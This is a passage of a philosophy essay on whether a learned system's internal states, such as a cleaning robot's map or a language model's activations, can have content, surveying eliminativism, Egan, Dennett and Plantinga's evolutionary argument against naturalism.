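# Whether a learned system's internal representations can be both physical and reliably about the world

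## The problem and the two unwelcome answers

Intentionality is the capacity of a thought, a sentence or a picture to be about something. A belief that the kettle is boiling, for example, is about a kettle. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, and philosophers of mind and language have worked ever since on the puzzles it raises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* surveys. One of these puzzles now also concerns neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers, who routinely describe a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network as representing a place or a face. The puzzle is how a state of a physical object, such as a brain or a computer, can be about anything, how it can be wrong, and why anyone should expect it to be mostly right.

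These questions arise for any learned system, meaning any physical system whose internal organisation was produced by a process that rewards success. Evolution and machine learning training are both such processes. Many philosophers approach these questions as naturalists. They hold that minds and their contents are part of the physical world and can be explained without taking meaning as basic.

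### A robot with a map

A cleaning robot in a small flat might use a neural network to convert readings from its wheels, bumper and range sensor into motor commands. After an hour, some of the numbers inside the network have come to depend on the layout of the rooms. Others change as the robot moves, and an engineer can work out the robot's location from them. Together these numbers amount to a map with the robot's position marked on it.

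*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts classical robots, which build maps using an explicit procedure that engineers wrote, with networks trained end to end from sensor readings to actions, which have to learn any mapping implicitly.

Frances Egan's *How to think about mental content* (2014) distinguishes two things that "representation" can mean, the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here a pattern of activation in the robot's circuits, with causes and effects like any other physical state. The content is what the vehicle represents as being the case, for instance that a wall stands to the left of the fridge. The vehicle has a voltage and a location on a chip, but only the content can be true or false.

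If the owner picks the robot up in the kitchen and sets it down in the bedroom, which roboticists call kidnapping, the marker stays in the kitchen because the wheels did not turn. The robot then swerves around a fridge that is two rooms away. Every component works, but the map is wrong. This is misrepresentation, in which a vehicle has content that does not fit the facts. The marker is also a case of self-representation, because its content concerns the system that contains it. Self-representation in this sense requires neither consciousness nor a concept of the self.

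Training put the map there. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the fixed numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and its activations are the numbers that result at each stage. Engineers start with random weights, run the network, and compute a single number, the loss, that measures how badly it did. The training program uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then takes a small step downhill by replacing each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Repeating this millions of times is called gradient descent. For a cleaning robot, the engineers have no list of correct motor commands to compare with, so they use reinforcement learning. They score whole runs, say by floor cleaned minus collisions, with no term for having a map, and the program adjusts the weights so that commands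 which led to high scores become more likely.

Maps can nevertheless appear. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained networks to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their own motion and were rewarded only for approaching and reaching the target. They reached it 95.1% of the time in houses that were new to them, while agents without memory almost never did. The researchers reconstructed maps of the free floor space from the agents' memory. A simple classifier could also detect from that memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last move had ended in a collision, although the agents had no collision sensor. But the outcome depends on the training set-up. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports a different agent whose training objective included a term for predicting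 its own position. When the researchers removed that term, the organised spatial representations disappeared.

The kidnapped robot also has a real, though less tidy, counterpart. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes written out as text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a feature off a network's activations, to recover the model's picture of the maze. The picture blurred the walls but placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct for the maze decoded from the activations. The model seems to have been steering by a faulty map, but the experiment does not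 establish that the map caused the mistakes, because altering the activations at a single layer did not reliably change the moves.

### Brentano's difficulty

A physical relation can hold only between things that exist. If a robot bumps into a chair, both the robot and the chair exist. Brentano observed in a 1911 appendix that thinking seems to break this rule. A cause and its effect must both exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist.

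According to Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, readers often misread the passage on "intentional inexistence" in Brentano's 1874 book as raising the same worry. Brentano meant that the object of a thought exists inside the act of thinking. He also took the objects of both thought and science to be appearances, so thoughts about things that do not exist posed no special problem for him. The problem arose once he accepted that thoughts can be about things outside the mind. Three claims are then each plausible but jointly inconsistent: thinking about something is a relation between the thinker and that thing; a relation requires that both of its terms exist; and people think about things that do not exist. Crane remarks that Brentano's suggestion that thought is only "quasi-relational" did little more than name the difficulty.

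When a patch of sunlight in the hall disrupts the robot's range sensor, the network adds a box to the map. The sunlight causes the network's pattern of activation, and that pattern makes the robot take a detour. The sunlight and the detour are real, but the pattern is about a box that does not exist. So what a state is about cannot simply be whatever caused it.

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine presented this kind of difficulty as a choice. He agreed with Brentano's followers that nobody can translate talk of belief and meaning into the vocabulary of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can therefore either keep such talk and give up the view that everything is physical or, as Quine preferred, keep that view and give up the talk.

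### The dilemma

For learned systems the choice becomes sharper, because it touches the reasons for trusting any representation at all.

1. The robot's weights, activations and sensor readings explain every movement it makes. A patient engineer could calculate the next turn of the wheels from those numbers.
2. The calculation never mentions what the activations are about. The engineer could complete it without knowing that the robot was in a flat.
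3. Content therefore seems to add nothing to the explanation. Either the activations have no content, or they have content that does no work.
4. Suppose they have none. Human brains are physical too, and the same reasoning removes content from them. No state of anyone's brain is then true or false.
5. Observations and measurements count as evidence only if they are about something. Without content nobody has evidence for physics, and physics was the reason for believing that numbers in circuits explain what the robot does.
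6. Suppose instead that the activations have content that does no work. Training changes the weights according to how the activations affect a score. Content that affects nothing cannot affect the score, so training cannot favour true content over false.
7. If the robot's map is accurate, that is luck. Evolution and learning likewise act on what brains do, so the truth of human beliefs is luck as well, and people have no reason to trust them. Scepticism follows, and it extends to belief in physics.

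Philosophers call a view self-undermining if its truth would remove the grounds for believing it. Both answers appear to be self-undermining. Content eliminativists, who hold that no physical state really has content, dispute that their view undermines itself, and some critics of naturalism use the sceptical result as a reason to reject naturalism.

Egan illustrates the claim that content adds nothing with an example from the science of vision. David Marr's theory of early vision includes a filter that calculates how quickly light intensity changes across an image. The theory relies on the filter's mathematical description, which would still hold if the same mechanism were in an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved differently. Similarly, if the robot's sensor readings were played back to its network in a laboratory, the network would produce the same motor commands with no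 flat nearby. The linguist Noam Chomsky concludes from cases like Marr's that content has no explanatory role in cognitive science and belongs to the informal presentation of its theories. Egan thinks he goes too far, because the abilities that cognitive science tries to explain, such as seeing what is where, are already described in terms of content.

The most disputable step is inferring that content adds nothing because the explanation does not include it. A molecule-by-molecule account of the atmosphere would not include storms either, and few people conclude that storms do nothing. Whether content is related to activations the way a storm is related to molecules is a separate question, and a harder one, because content can be false, unlike a storm.

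### Evidence for physics

The trouble with denying content is one case of a more general problem, which Jessica Taylor describes in "Puzzles for Physicalists". The usual reason to believe physics is that it predicts the results of experiments. That reason presupposes someone who runs experiments and observes the results, so a physical account of the world has to allow for observers who have evidence for it. Otherwise, in Taylor's phrase, it fails to self-ratify. Identifying observations with certain brain events doesn't solve the problem, because the grounds for doing so come from physics, which is itself justified by observations. In *A sketch of answers for physicalists*, Chris Leong grants that justifying physics requires a concept of agents, and proposes describing each observation both as information processing and as physics. Taylor's own answer starts from the standpoint of an agent.

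Philosophers of physics have met the same problem. Some theories of quantum gravity contain no space or time at the fundamental level, yet every observation anyone has made was of something at some place and time. Huggett and Wüthrich (2012), in *Emergent Spacetime and Empirical (In)coherence*, follow Jeff Barrett in calling a theory empirically incoherent if its truth would undermine the empirical justification for believing it. A theory without fundamental space or time can avoid this incoherence if space and time emerge from what it does treat as fundamental. A physical theory on which observations could not have content would also be empirically incoherent.

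The argument against the robot applies to people too. Its seven steps work the same way with synapses in place of weights and firing neurons in place of activations. Many philosophers distinguish original content from derived content, the kind that ink on a page has because readers and writers give it a meaning. Perhaps the robot's map is likewise a map only because engineers treat it as one, but nobody stands outside the brain to give its states their meaning. Someone who wants to deny content to the robot but keep it for people has to explain why the argument succeeds only against the robot, and a naturalist has to find that difference in the physical world.

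### Five requirements

An account of content that avoids both outcomes has to pass five tests.

1. Content must be physical. What makes a pattern in the network a map of the flat has to be some fact about circuits, sensors, rooms or past training, a fact that one can state without words like "means" and "represents". The engineer's decision to read the pattern as a map will not do, because that decision is itself a state with content.

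2. Content must be able to be wrong. When the owner has carried the robot to the bedroom, the account has to deliver the verdict that the marker still represents the robot as being in the kitchen. If the marker represented whatever place the robot happened to be in, it could never be mistaken. Egan notes that naturalistic theories often founder on this requirement. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought it essential all the same: only a system with the power to get things wrong has, in its power to get them right, something close to meaning.

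3. Content must be relevant to behaviour. The robot goes around the table, and it should be correct to say that it does so because its map shows a table there. Dretske wanted a theory to explain how content "gets its hands on the steering wheel". An account fails here if the activations do all the steering and the content merely comes along.

4. The process that produced the content must tie it to truth. Usefulness alone is too weak a tie. Suppose that the engineers' score takes off ten points for a collision and one for a missed patch of dust. A network whose map shows every chair leg at twice its real width might then outscore a network with an accurate map. Its content would guide the robot well and still be wrong about chairs. The account has to explain when training favours accuracy and when it favours a profitable error.

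5. The account's own believers must have content that meets the other four tests. An engineer sees the marker in the kitchen and the robot in the bedroom, and concludes that the map is wrong. She reaches that conclusion with a brain that evolution and learning shaped. If the account, applied to her brain, implied that her conclusion was about nothing, or was right only by luck, she would have no reason to believe what the account tells her about the robot.

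## The view that content does not exist or is only our description

Content eliminativists deny that any physical fact makes a pattern in the robot's network a map. On their view, no pattern is about the flat, so nobody has to explain how one could be. Egan and Daniel Dennett still speak of content, but they tie it to how theorists describe and predict a system.

### The case for elimination

Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) argues that everyday talk of beliefs, desires and other states described with a "that" clause, as in "she believes that the kettle is boiling", amounts to a theory. People use it to predict behaviour by rough laws, for instance that someone who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen will probably go there. Like any theory, it can be false, and Churchland argues that it explains little about sleep, learning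 or mental illness. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, quote his verdict that it is "a radically false theory", which a completed neuroscience will displace. They think his argument is valid but reject its premise that everyday psychology is an empirical theory.

Even if Churchland is right, brains may still represent the world in some format that the word "belief" describes poorly. Alex Rosenberg's argument is broader. He asks how a clump of matter, such as a brain, could be about something else. A clump of matter has a mass, a location, causes and effects, and none of these is aboutness. If a second clump interprets the first, the same question arises about the second. The blog post *A Guide to Reality, Part 14* (2014) quotes his conclusion that "there is no aboutness in reality." In his view, people think otherwise because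 introspection misleads them, much as a cinema audience sees movement in a series of still pictures.

Rosenberg also argues that all the facts about a brain together don't settle which propositions its states contain. The same problem arises for the robot, because the pattern that goes with walls goes equally well with surfaces that reflect the range sensor's beam, and with places where driving on used to lose it points. The circuits work the same way whichever of these the pattern is about. Schweizer's *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind* makes a similar point about computation in general, that any formal system has many interpretations. For example, to prove his incompleteness theorems, Kurt Gödel took a system designed to be about numbers and read its formulas as statements about the system's own proofs.

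Schweizer's point holds for symbols that a machine rearranges in isolation. But the robot's sensors tie its patterns to this flat and not to the one upstairs. The sensors don't settle whether a pattern means "wall" or "reflecting surface", but having two close candidates for its meaning is very different from having no content.

Veit (2022) gives the most systematic defence in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*. He calls his position global content eliminativism because, unlike the Churchlands' view, it leaves no room for content even in a community's public language. In the 1980s, philosophers were optimistic that they would soon explain content in physical terms, but no theory has won general agreement since. Veit argues that after decades of failure, elimination should be the default. He adds that it would barely affect neuroscience, because many neuroscientists who say "representation"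 mean only that a brain state correlates with something or resembles it. Rosenberg likewise points to Eric Kandel's work on memory, which explains how information is stored by new wiring between neurons and by genes that help grow new synapses.

Dennett compared Rosenberg to Antoine Magnan, who is remembered for arguing that bees cannot fly. Veit replies that naturalists should not conclude that science can accommodate something just because it seems obvious. That is fair, but past failures to explain content in physical terms are also only weak evidence against it. Breeders knew that offspring inherit traits long before anyone knew what genes were made of. A neuroscientist who uses "representation" to mean only correlation can report that the robot's marker usually goes with its position and today does not, but cannot say that the marker is wrong, because a correlation cannot be mistaken.

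### Hegarty's dilemma

Some naturalists may end up as eliminativists without intending to. *A Dilemma for Naturalistic Theories of Intentionality* (Hegarty 2021) starts from the thesis that a state is mental if and only if it has original, not derived, representational content. Many philosophers trace this thesis to Brentano. If the thesis is true, a physical explanation of representation would also be a physical explanation of the mind.

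Theories that reduce representation to causes or biological functions apply to many mindless things. Critics have objected that Ruth Millikan's theory implies that saliva represents food, and that William Ramsey's implies that the internal clocks of plants are representational. A naturalist who accepts Brentano's thesis must then count the plant's clock as a mental state. Hegarty regards this as giving up the ordinary category of the mental, and asks what psychology would then study. A naturalist who rejects the thesis can keep plants out of the category, but has explained only representation and must still explain what makes a state mental.

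Millikan's defenders can say that she never set out to analyse the ordinary concept. She wanted one hypothesis to cover bee dances, sentences and beliefs, and a good hypothesis may overturn intuitions. Hegarty replies that this defence still eliminates the ordinary category and only justifies doing so. But a category can be extended without being eliminated, as the category of stars was when astronomers added the Sun to it.

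More importantly, Hegarty's dilemma threatens our account of the mental, not content. On these theories, even saliva and plants have content. The robot's map can represent the flat without being a mental state, so rejecting Brentano's thesis that only mental states have content makes little difference in the robot's case. Hegarty himself says the dilemma is not fatal.

Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards water with little oxygen, and these magnets count as representations under both Millikan's and Dretske's theories. Critics reply that cause and effect explain the bacterium's course as completely as they explain the movement of iron filings. If systems this simple have content, then content may explain nothing even where it exists.

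### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

Lynne Rudder Baker in 1987 and Paul Boghossian in 1990 charged eliminativists with undermining their own position, because accepting a view ordinarily means believing it and arguing for it means saying something meaningful. Another version of the charge is that eliminativists call ascriptions of belief false, but a meaningless sentence cannot be false.

Churchland replied that the charge of self-refutation assumes that assertion requires content, which is the claim in dispute. Churchland compared it to a parody argument for the old theory that living things contain a vital spirit. In the parody, a defender of the theory argues that if there were no vital spirit, anyone denying it would be dead and unable to deny anything. This argument fails because it assumes that life requires vital spirit, which the opponent rejects.

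The parody is convincing partly because biologists have another account of being alive, and eliminativists likewise need another account of asserting. *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind* (Parent 2022), which is agnostic about eliminativism, sketches one. On this account, a person *upholds* p if and only if that person is disposed to utter "p" under Normal conditions. "Normal" is Millikan's term for the conditions that explain why a practice persists, even if they are rare. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, for example, but the few that do explain why bodies keep making them. An uttered sentence is a string of symbols that can be used in further inferences, which are themselves rearrangements of symbols. Affirming that "p" is true is computationally the same as affirming "p".

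Parent can also explain how aboutness could be an illusion, as Rosenberg claims, without contradiction. The illusion may be only a sensation that disposes people to say sentences such as "my thought is about Paris", so it need not represent anything falsely, as illusions seem to do.

Eliminativists can defend their view without claiming to believe it, so the charge of outright contradiction fails. It is harder to say whether they can have evidence for the view.

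Suppose an eliminativist cites Kandel's work as evidence that learning changes synapses. On Parent's account, laboratory work left some scientists disposed to utter sentences about synapses. The obvious reason for anyone else to treat these utterances as evidence is that such scientists tend to say "the synapse grew" when a synapse has grown. Parent relies on this kind of link when comparing the sentence "a cat is on the mat" to a thermometer reading, from which people can infer the temperature.

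But suppose an utterance normally occurs with some condition in the world, can occur without it, and persists in a community because of that link. It then meets nearly all the requirements of functional theories of content, so an eliminativist who relies on the link has reintroduced content under another name. Without the link, the eliminativist has strings of symbols and no reason to prefer "learning changes synapses" to its negation. The reply to Baker and Boghossian therefore does not save the eliminativist's claim to have evidence.

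Veit concedes that eliminativists have yet to build a theory of knowledge. He suggests starting from James Gibson's notion of affordances, the opportunities for action that an animal's surroundings provide. For example, a doorway lets the robot pass through. It is less clear what action a measurement of a distant star makes possible for an astronomer.

### Content as a gloss or a prediction

Egan's view is milder. She thinks that vehicles are as real as genes, and that content belongs to the way theorists explain what the vehicles do. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the division with an adding machine. One mapping, f_R, groups the machine's physical states into symbols. Another, f_I, assigns a number to each symbol. The machine adds if, whenever states p₁ and p₂ cause it to enter state p₃,

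f_I(f_R(p₃)) = f_I(f_R(p₁)) + f_I(f_R(p₂)).

The first mapping identifies the causes at work, and the second interprets them. When the subject is vision or navigation rather than arithmetic, the choice of interpretation depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain.

Egan holds that a theory of vision, strictly speaking, describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, how the mechanism computes it, and relevant facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in brightness often mark the edges of objects. On this view, these are enough to explain why the animal sees well. Saying that a state "represents an edge" is a gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability the theory is meant to explain.

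Egan makes the point with an invented device called Visua, whose states vary with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical device vary with shadows. A textbook for both planets would have to say that the device represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Readers on Earth find this clumsy and prefer the old edition, which says that the device represents edges. The two editions describe the same device differently only because their readers differ.

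Egan's account allows for error. In dim light the device may respond to a shadow as it would to an edge. It still computes the same function but fails at the task of seeing what is where, so relative to that task it misrepresents the shadow. The kidnapped robot's marker is wrong in the same sense. But Egan rejects Dretske's demand that content should affect behaviour. She says content is abstract and "doesn't causally explain anything".

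William Bechtel objects that neuroscientists investigate content from the start. For example, neurons called place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and researchers set out to learn what these cells represent. Egan replies that once the researchers know what makes a cell fire and what its firing does, they have finished the theoretical work. She grants that guesses about content helped them find the mechanism.

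Dennett judges the system from outside. Veit quotes his description of a true believer as a "system whose behaviour is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". The strategy is to treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. After the kidnapping, the owner can suppose that the robot believes it is in the kitchen, and so predict that it will swerve when nothing is in its way.

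The philosopher John Haugeland noted that a mousetrap also seems to pass Dennett's test, because we can say that it "wants" to kill a mouse and "believes" that one is in reach. Dennett accepts that no theoretical threshold separates such cases from literal believers. A defender of Dennett can add that we can predict the mousetrap just as well from its spring, whereas few owners could predict their robot from its weights. But Rosenberg agrees that ascribing beliefs is useful for prediction and concludes that the ascriptions are useful fictions, so predictive success alone does not decide between him and Dennett.

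### Neander's objection

In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Karen Neander doubts that a view like Egan's is stable. A content pragmatist, in her sense, denies that content is real but recommends ascribing it wherever that suits the explanation. Neander compares this view with three rivals: dualism, on which content is a basic part of the world; eliminativism; and naturalism, on which content is real but depends on facts that are not themselves about anything.

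Neander illustrates the appeal of the pragmatist view with toads. A toad hunts anything of the right size that is long and moves lengthwise, and certain cells in its brain fire rapidly when it sees such a thing. The cells could be said to represent prey, food or something worm-like. If they represent food, the toad is mistaken when it sees a strip of cardboard moved like a worm, but if they represent worm-like things, it sees the cardboard correctly. The pragmatist chooses among these descriptions according to the purpose of the explanation. Neander answers that an ecologist who explains what toads eat needs the concept of prey, but the toad does not. She argues that only explanations of the toad's vision bear on what it represents, and she thinks these favour "worm-like".

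Her larger argument is that pragmatism leads towards dualism, eliminativism or naturalism, depending on how it is developed. Explanatory aims are about something, so they have content too. If they determine which content is appropriate, and nothing explains their own content, the pragmatist has made content basic, as dualists do. The pragmatist also has to say whether ascribing content will always be useful to science. If it will not, pragmatism is a form of eliminativism that keeps content for now. If it will, it is hard to see why content should count as unreal, and the view moves towards naturalism.

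In the online discussion of the paper, Egan replied that her account describes how cognitive scientists ascribe content and is not a theory of what content really is. She denied that it is dualist, because content in the gloss is an aid to explanation and not a basic ingredient. She also denied that it is eliminativist, because people will need the gloss for as long as they see themselves as rational creatures who solve problems and make mistakes. She is agnostic about whether naturalists will succeed. Neander responded that in that case the view does not compete with the other three.

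Egan makes her answer work by narrowing her claim. Her account does not explain how the purposes of the scientist who selects the gloss can be about anything.

### Language models and the next token

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the main phase of training, engineers adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Sceptics often conclude that such a model only predicts tokens, and that people who speak of what it represents or believes are projecting.

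Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It overlooks later training, in which engineers use, for example, human rankings of answers to favour helpful and honest ones. It also treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. The navigation agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained, for instance, formed maps even though nobody had rewarded them for it. In one of the experiments that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers trained models only on sentences whose subject stood next to its verb. The models still made subject and verb agree when many words came between them, an ability that nobody could have inferred from the training objective.

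The reply shows only that we cannot tell from the training objective whether language models have content, and that someone has to examine the trained network. An eliminativist can still claim that, whatever the network has learned, it only does arithmetic on activations. But this is the general argument that content adds nothing, and it applies to brains as well.

The milder views are easier to apply to language models. On Egan's view, researchers who find an activation pattern that controls whether the next verb is plural may say that it represents a plural subject, because that wording suits a question about grammar. On Dennett's view, a model has beliefs to the extent that ascribing them predicts what it will write. Millière and Buckner describe a related but bolder view from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that people reliably and literally say that models answer questions,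 and that whatever answers a question must have the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. Critics point out that a model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt. This also matters for Dennett's view, because ascribing a settled belief predicts a model's answers badly when rephrasing the question reverses them.

### How the views score

| Requirement | Global eliminativism | Egan's gloss | Dennett's stance |
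|---|---|---|---|
| Content is physical | No content to locate | Vehicles are; content depends partly on theorists' aims | Yes, if being predictable is a physical fact |
| Content can be wrong | No | Yes, relative to a task | Yes, when a false belief gives the best prediction |
| Content is relevant to behaviour | No | No, the vehicles do the work | It predicts behaviour, but need not match any inner cause |
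| The process that produced content ties it to truth | No | The theory explains success without mentioning content | Not explained |
| The account's believers have content | No | Not explained | Yes, since people are predictable in this way |

Churchland's narrower view has no column because its score depends on what replaces belief. If a future neuroscience describes brain states that can be accurate or inaccurate, the view could in principle meet all five requirements. Otherwise, it has the same problem with evidence as the eliminativist's view.

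Dennett's intentional stance is the strongest of these views, but its account of how content is tied to truth is weak. The interpreter starts by attributing to a system the beliefs it ought to have in its situation, most of them true, and so supplies much of the accuracy. One example is the robot whose training punished collisions so heavily that it keeps far away from every chair leg. One interpreter could say the robot believes the legs are twice their real width and is willing to pass close to them. Another could say it knows their real width and prefers to keep its distance. Both interpretations predict the same path across the room, but the robot's map is false only under the first.

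## The view that a physical mind has no reason to trust itself

Dennett's interpreter starts by assuming that most of a system's beliefs are true. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that naturalists have no right to assume this, even about their own beliefs. He has revised the argument several times since 1991 and gives a compact version in *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (2007), an essay for the website Internet Infidels.

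Plantinga defines naturalism as the view that there is no God or anything like God. His argument also depends on the view that people are wholly material, which he says nearly all naturalists hold. Cross points out in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism* that the argument is meant to show that nobody who understands it can rationally believe in both naturalism and evolution, however good the evidence for them. It is not meant to show that naturalism is false.

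### Plantinga's argument

N stands for naturalism, E for the claim that human faculties evolved as current biology describes, and R for the claim that those faculties are reliable. Plantinga takes reliability to require that about three quarters of the beliefs the faculties produce are true.

1. Natural selection preserves behaviour that helps animals survive and reproduce. It can affect beliefs only through their connection with behaviour.
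2. If people are material, a belief is a structure of neurons. Its physical properties, such as its connections and firing rates, move the muscles. Its content probably does not.
3. The survival of our ancestors is therefore little reason to think that our beliefs are true. The probability of R given N and E, written P(R|N&E), is either low or impossible to estimate.
4. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a defeater for R, meaning a reason that makes it irrational to go on believing R.
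5. All her beliefs come from the faculties in question, so she has a defeater for every one of them, including N and E.

To keep readers from relying on what they know about themselves, Plantinga asks them to estimate the probability for an imaginary species with the same kind of origin. He lets C stand for the claim that content helps to cause behaviour, and averages over the two possibilities:

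P(R|N&E) = P(R|N&E&C) × P(C|N&E) + P(R|N&E&not-C) × P(not-C|N&E).

His rough estimates give 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. In a note he considers giving C and not-C equal weight, which raises the result to 0.55 and makes reliability more likely than not. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the probability that content has no effect.

Plantinga also doubts that useful behaviour requires true beliefs, even when the content of beliefs affects behaviour. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who runs away from a tiger. Paul might think the tiger is a friendly cat, want to stroke it, and believe that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Or he might believe that everything around him is a witch, in which case beliefs such as "this witch is good to eat" would all be false but still keep him fed.

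Draper (2007) replies in *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism* with the example of an alligator in a bathtub. A bather who mistakes it for a dangerous mermaid will stay out of the water, but most of the other mistakes he could make, such as taking it for a rubber duck, would get him killed. His survival is therefore evidence that he correctly perceives what is in the tub. In the witch example, someone who thinks "this witch is a dangerous alligator" also believes, correctly, that the thing is an alligator and that it is dangerous.

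Natural selection can also favor only variants that actually arise. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, observe that zebras never evolved machine guns to use against lions because no zebra was ever born with one. Plantinga would have to show that brains pairing each false belief with a desire that cancels the error's effect on behavior were available to our ancestors, not just that philosophers can imagine them.

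### A hundred coin tosses

Plantinga's most striking figures come from a simple calculation. He holds that, for a material creature, the truth of a belief makes no difference to whether the belief is useful, so each belief is as likely to be false as true. Suppose the creature has 100 such beliefs and that they are independent, so that learning that one is true would not change the odds for the others. The chance that at least 75 are true equals the chance of at least 75 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Writing C(100,k) for the number of ways to choose k beliefs out of 100, that is

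[C(100,75) + C(100,76) + … + C(100,100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000028,

or about one in 3.5 million. With 1,000 beliefs the chance of reaching three quarters is below 10⁻⁵⁸.

Beliefs tend to be right or wrong together, unlike separate coin tosses. Thousands of the cleaning robot's position estimates depend on its wheel sensor, so they are right if the sensor is well calibrated and wrong if it slips. Human eyesight is similar. Plantinga (2007) allows for this in his reply to Draper, *Against “Sensible” Naturalism*, but answers that even with complete dependence the probability of R could not exceed one half. The maximum is actually two thirds. Each of 100 beliefs could still have an even chance of being true if there were a two-in-three chance that exactly 75 were true and a one-in-three chance that none were. But Plantinga needs only a low or middling probability, and dropping independence does not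 guarantee the naturalist a high one.

The even chance that a belief is true is easier to dispute. Plantinga draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's remark that brains evolved to put body parts where they need to be, with truth mattering much less. Fitelson and Sober accept that if we already know how useful a creature's behaviour is, knowing whether its beliefs are true doesn't further help us predict whether they will spread. But they deny it follows that true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones. Similarly, someone who already knows a storm is coming learns nothing more about tomorrow's rain from a barometer, but for someone who doesn't know, the reading is still a good guide to rain.

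Suppose engineers build 200 cleaning robots, half with accurate maps and half with inaccurate ones, and keep only those that clean a flat without a collision. If 80 of the robots with accurate maps pass and 20 of the others do, 80% of the robots they keep have accurate maps, even though the engineers never inspected the maps. Selection on behaviour can favour truth in this way if truth and good behaviour tend to go together. Whether they do in practice is an empirical question, but Plantinga has a general reason to think that they would not in material creatures.

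### Content and causal exclusion

Plantinga asks what would happen if the group of neurons that constitutes someone's belief that there is beer in the fridge had the same physical properties but a different content. The same impulses would travel down the same nerves and contract the same muscles. He infers that the content has no influence on what the person does. He calls this view semantic epiphenomenalism and thinks materialists can hardly avoid it.

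Philosophers of mind call the underlying worry the causal exclusion problem. Every bodily movement has physical causes that are sufficient to produce it. If content is distinct from those causes, then either every action has two complete sets of causes, which seems excessive, or content has no effect. The same problem arises for the robot, because the engineer can calculate its next turn without mentioning the flat.

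The reasoning works only if content is something in addition to the physical causes. If content instead consists in physical facts, as a storm consists in the movements of molecules, it is not a competing cause. The thought experiment then describes something impossible, because a belief's content could not change while all the relevant physical properties stayed the same.

This reply is harder to apply to content than to storms, because what a representation is about may depend partly on facts outside the head. Two identical robots in identical flats would have the same activations, but each would have a map of its own flat. Plantinga allows for this by letting content depend on the environment as well as on neurons. A naturalist then has to show how facts about surroundings or history can help explain a movement whose immediate causes are all inside the body.

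Plantinga considers Dretske's attempt one of the most promising, but rejects it because it would not distinguish between beliefs that are necessarily true together, such as the beliefs that a figure has three straight sides and that it has three angles. This is a fair objection to how finely the theory divides contents, but it gives no reason to think that the coarser contents have no causal role.

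### Whether truth makes a difference

Plantinga also argues that the identity reply would not help. If having a certain content just is having certain neural properties, then content causes behaviour. But he says those properties will be equally adaptive whether the content is true or false, because they affect behaviour the same way in both cases.

The kidnapped robot is a counterexample. Its activations produce the same swerve in both rooms, but the swerve that avoids a collision in the kitchen may cause one in the bedroom. The surroundings determine both whether a movement is useful and whether the marker is right. So a process that rewards useful movements can be sensitive to truth, even though the marker's truth has no additional physical effect on the wheels.

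Plantinga gives a better answer in his reply to Draper. He agrees that an animal needs what he calls indicators to survive. These are internal states that track things around it and connect to its muscles, such as those a frog needs to catch a fly. But an indicator need not be a belief, and an animal could have indicators while its beliefs were about something else. The man in the bath with the alligator might leap out at the right moment while believing that he is sitting under a tree eating mangoes. If laws of nature attach contents to brain states, naturalism gives no reason to expect those contents to be true. Plantinga says God would have had a reason to choose laws that attach true contents.

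In this answer, Plantinga grants that evolution can produce states that track the world, but he now doubts that the contents of beliefs match what those states track. If separate laws assigned contents to brain states, true belief would indeed be luck. Draper faces this difficulty because he too holds that content is not identical to any physical property. But most naturalistic theories of content have no such laws. On those theories, a state is about alligators partly because of how it is connected with alligators, and the state that gets the man out of the bath could not be about mangoes without some suitable connection with mangoes. Cross therefore lists the prospects for a naturalistic theory of content among the questions on which the outcome of the whole dispute depends.

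### Whether a low probability is a defeater

If P(R|N&E) is low, Plantinga argues, the naturalist is like someone who believes she has taken a pill, XX, that makes most people's thinking unreliable. She could not restore her confidence by having a laboratory test her reasoning, because she would need that same reasoning to trust the result. For the case where nobody can estimate the probability, he gives the example of a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and sabotages some of the stock. A buyer who cannot tell how likely her thermometer is to work should not rely on it.

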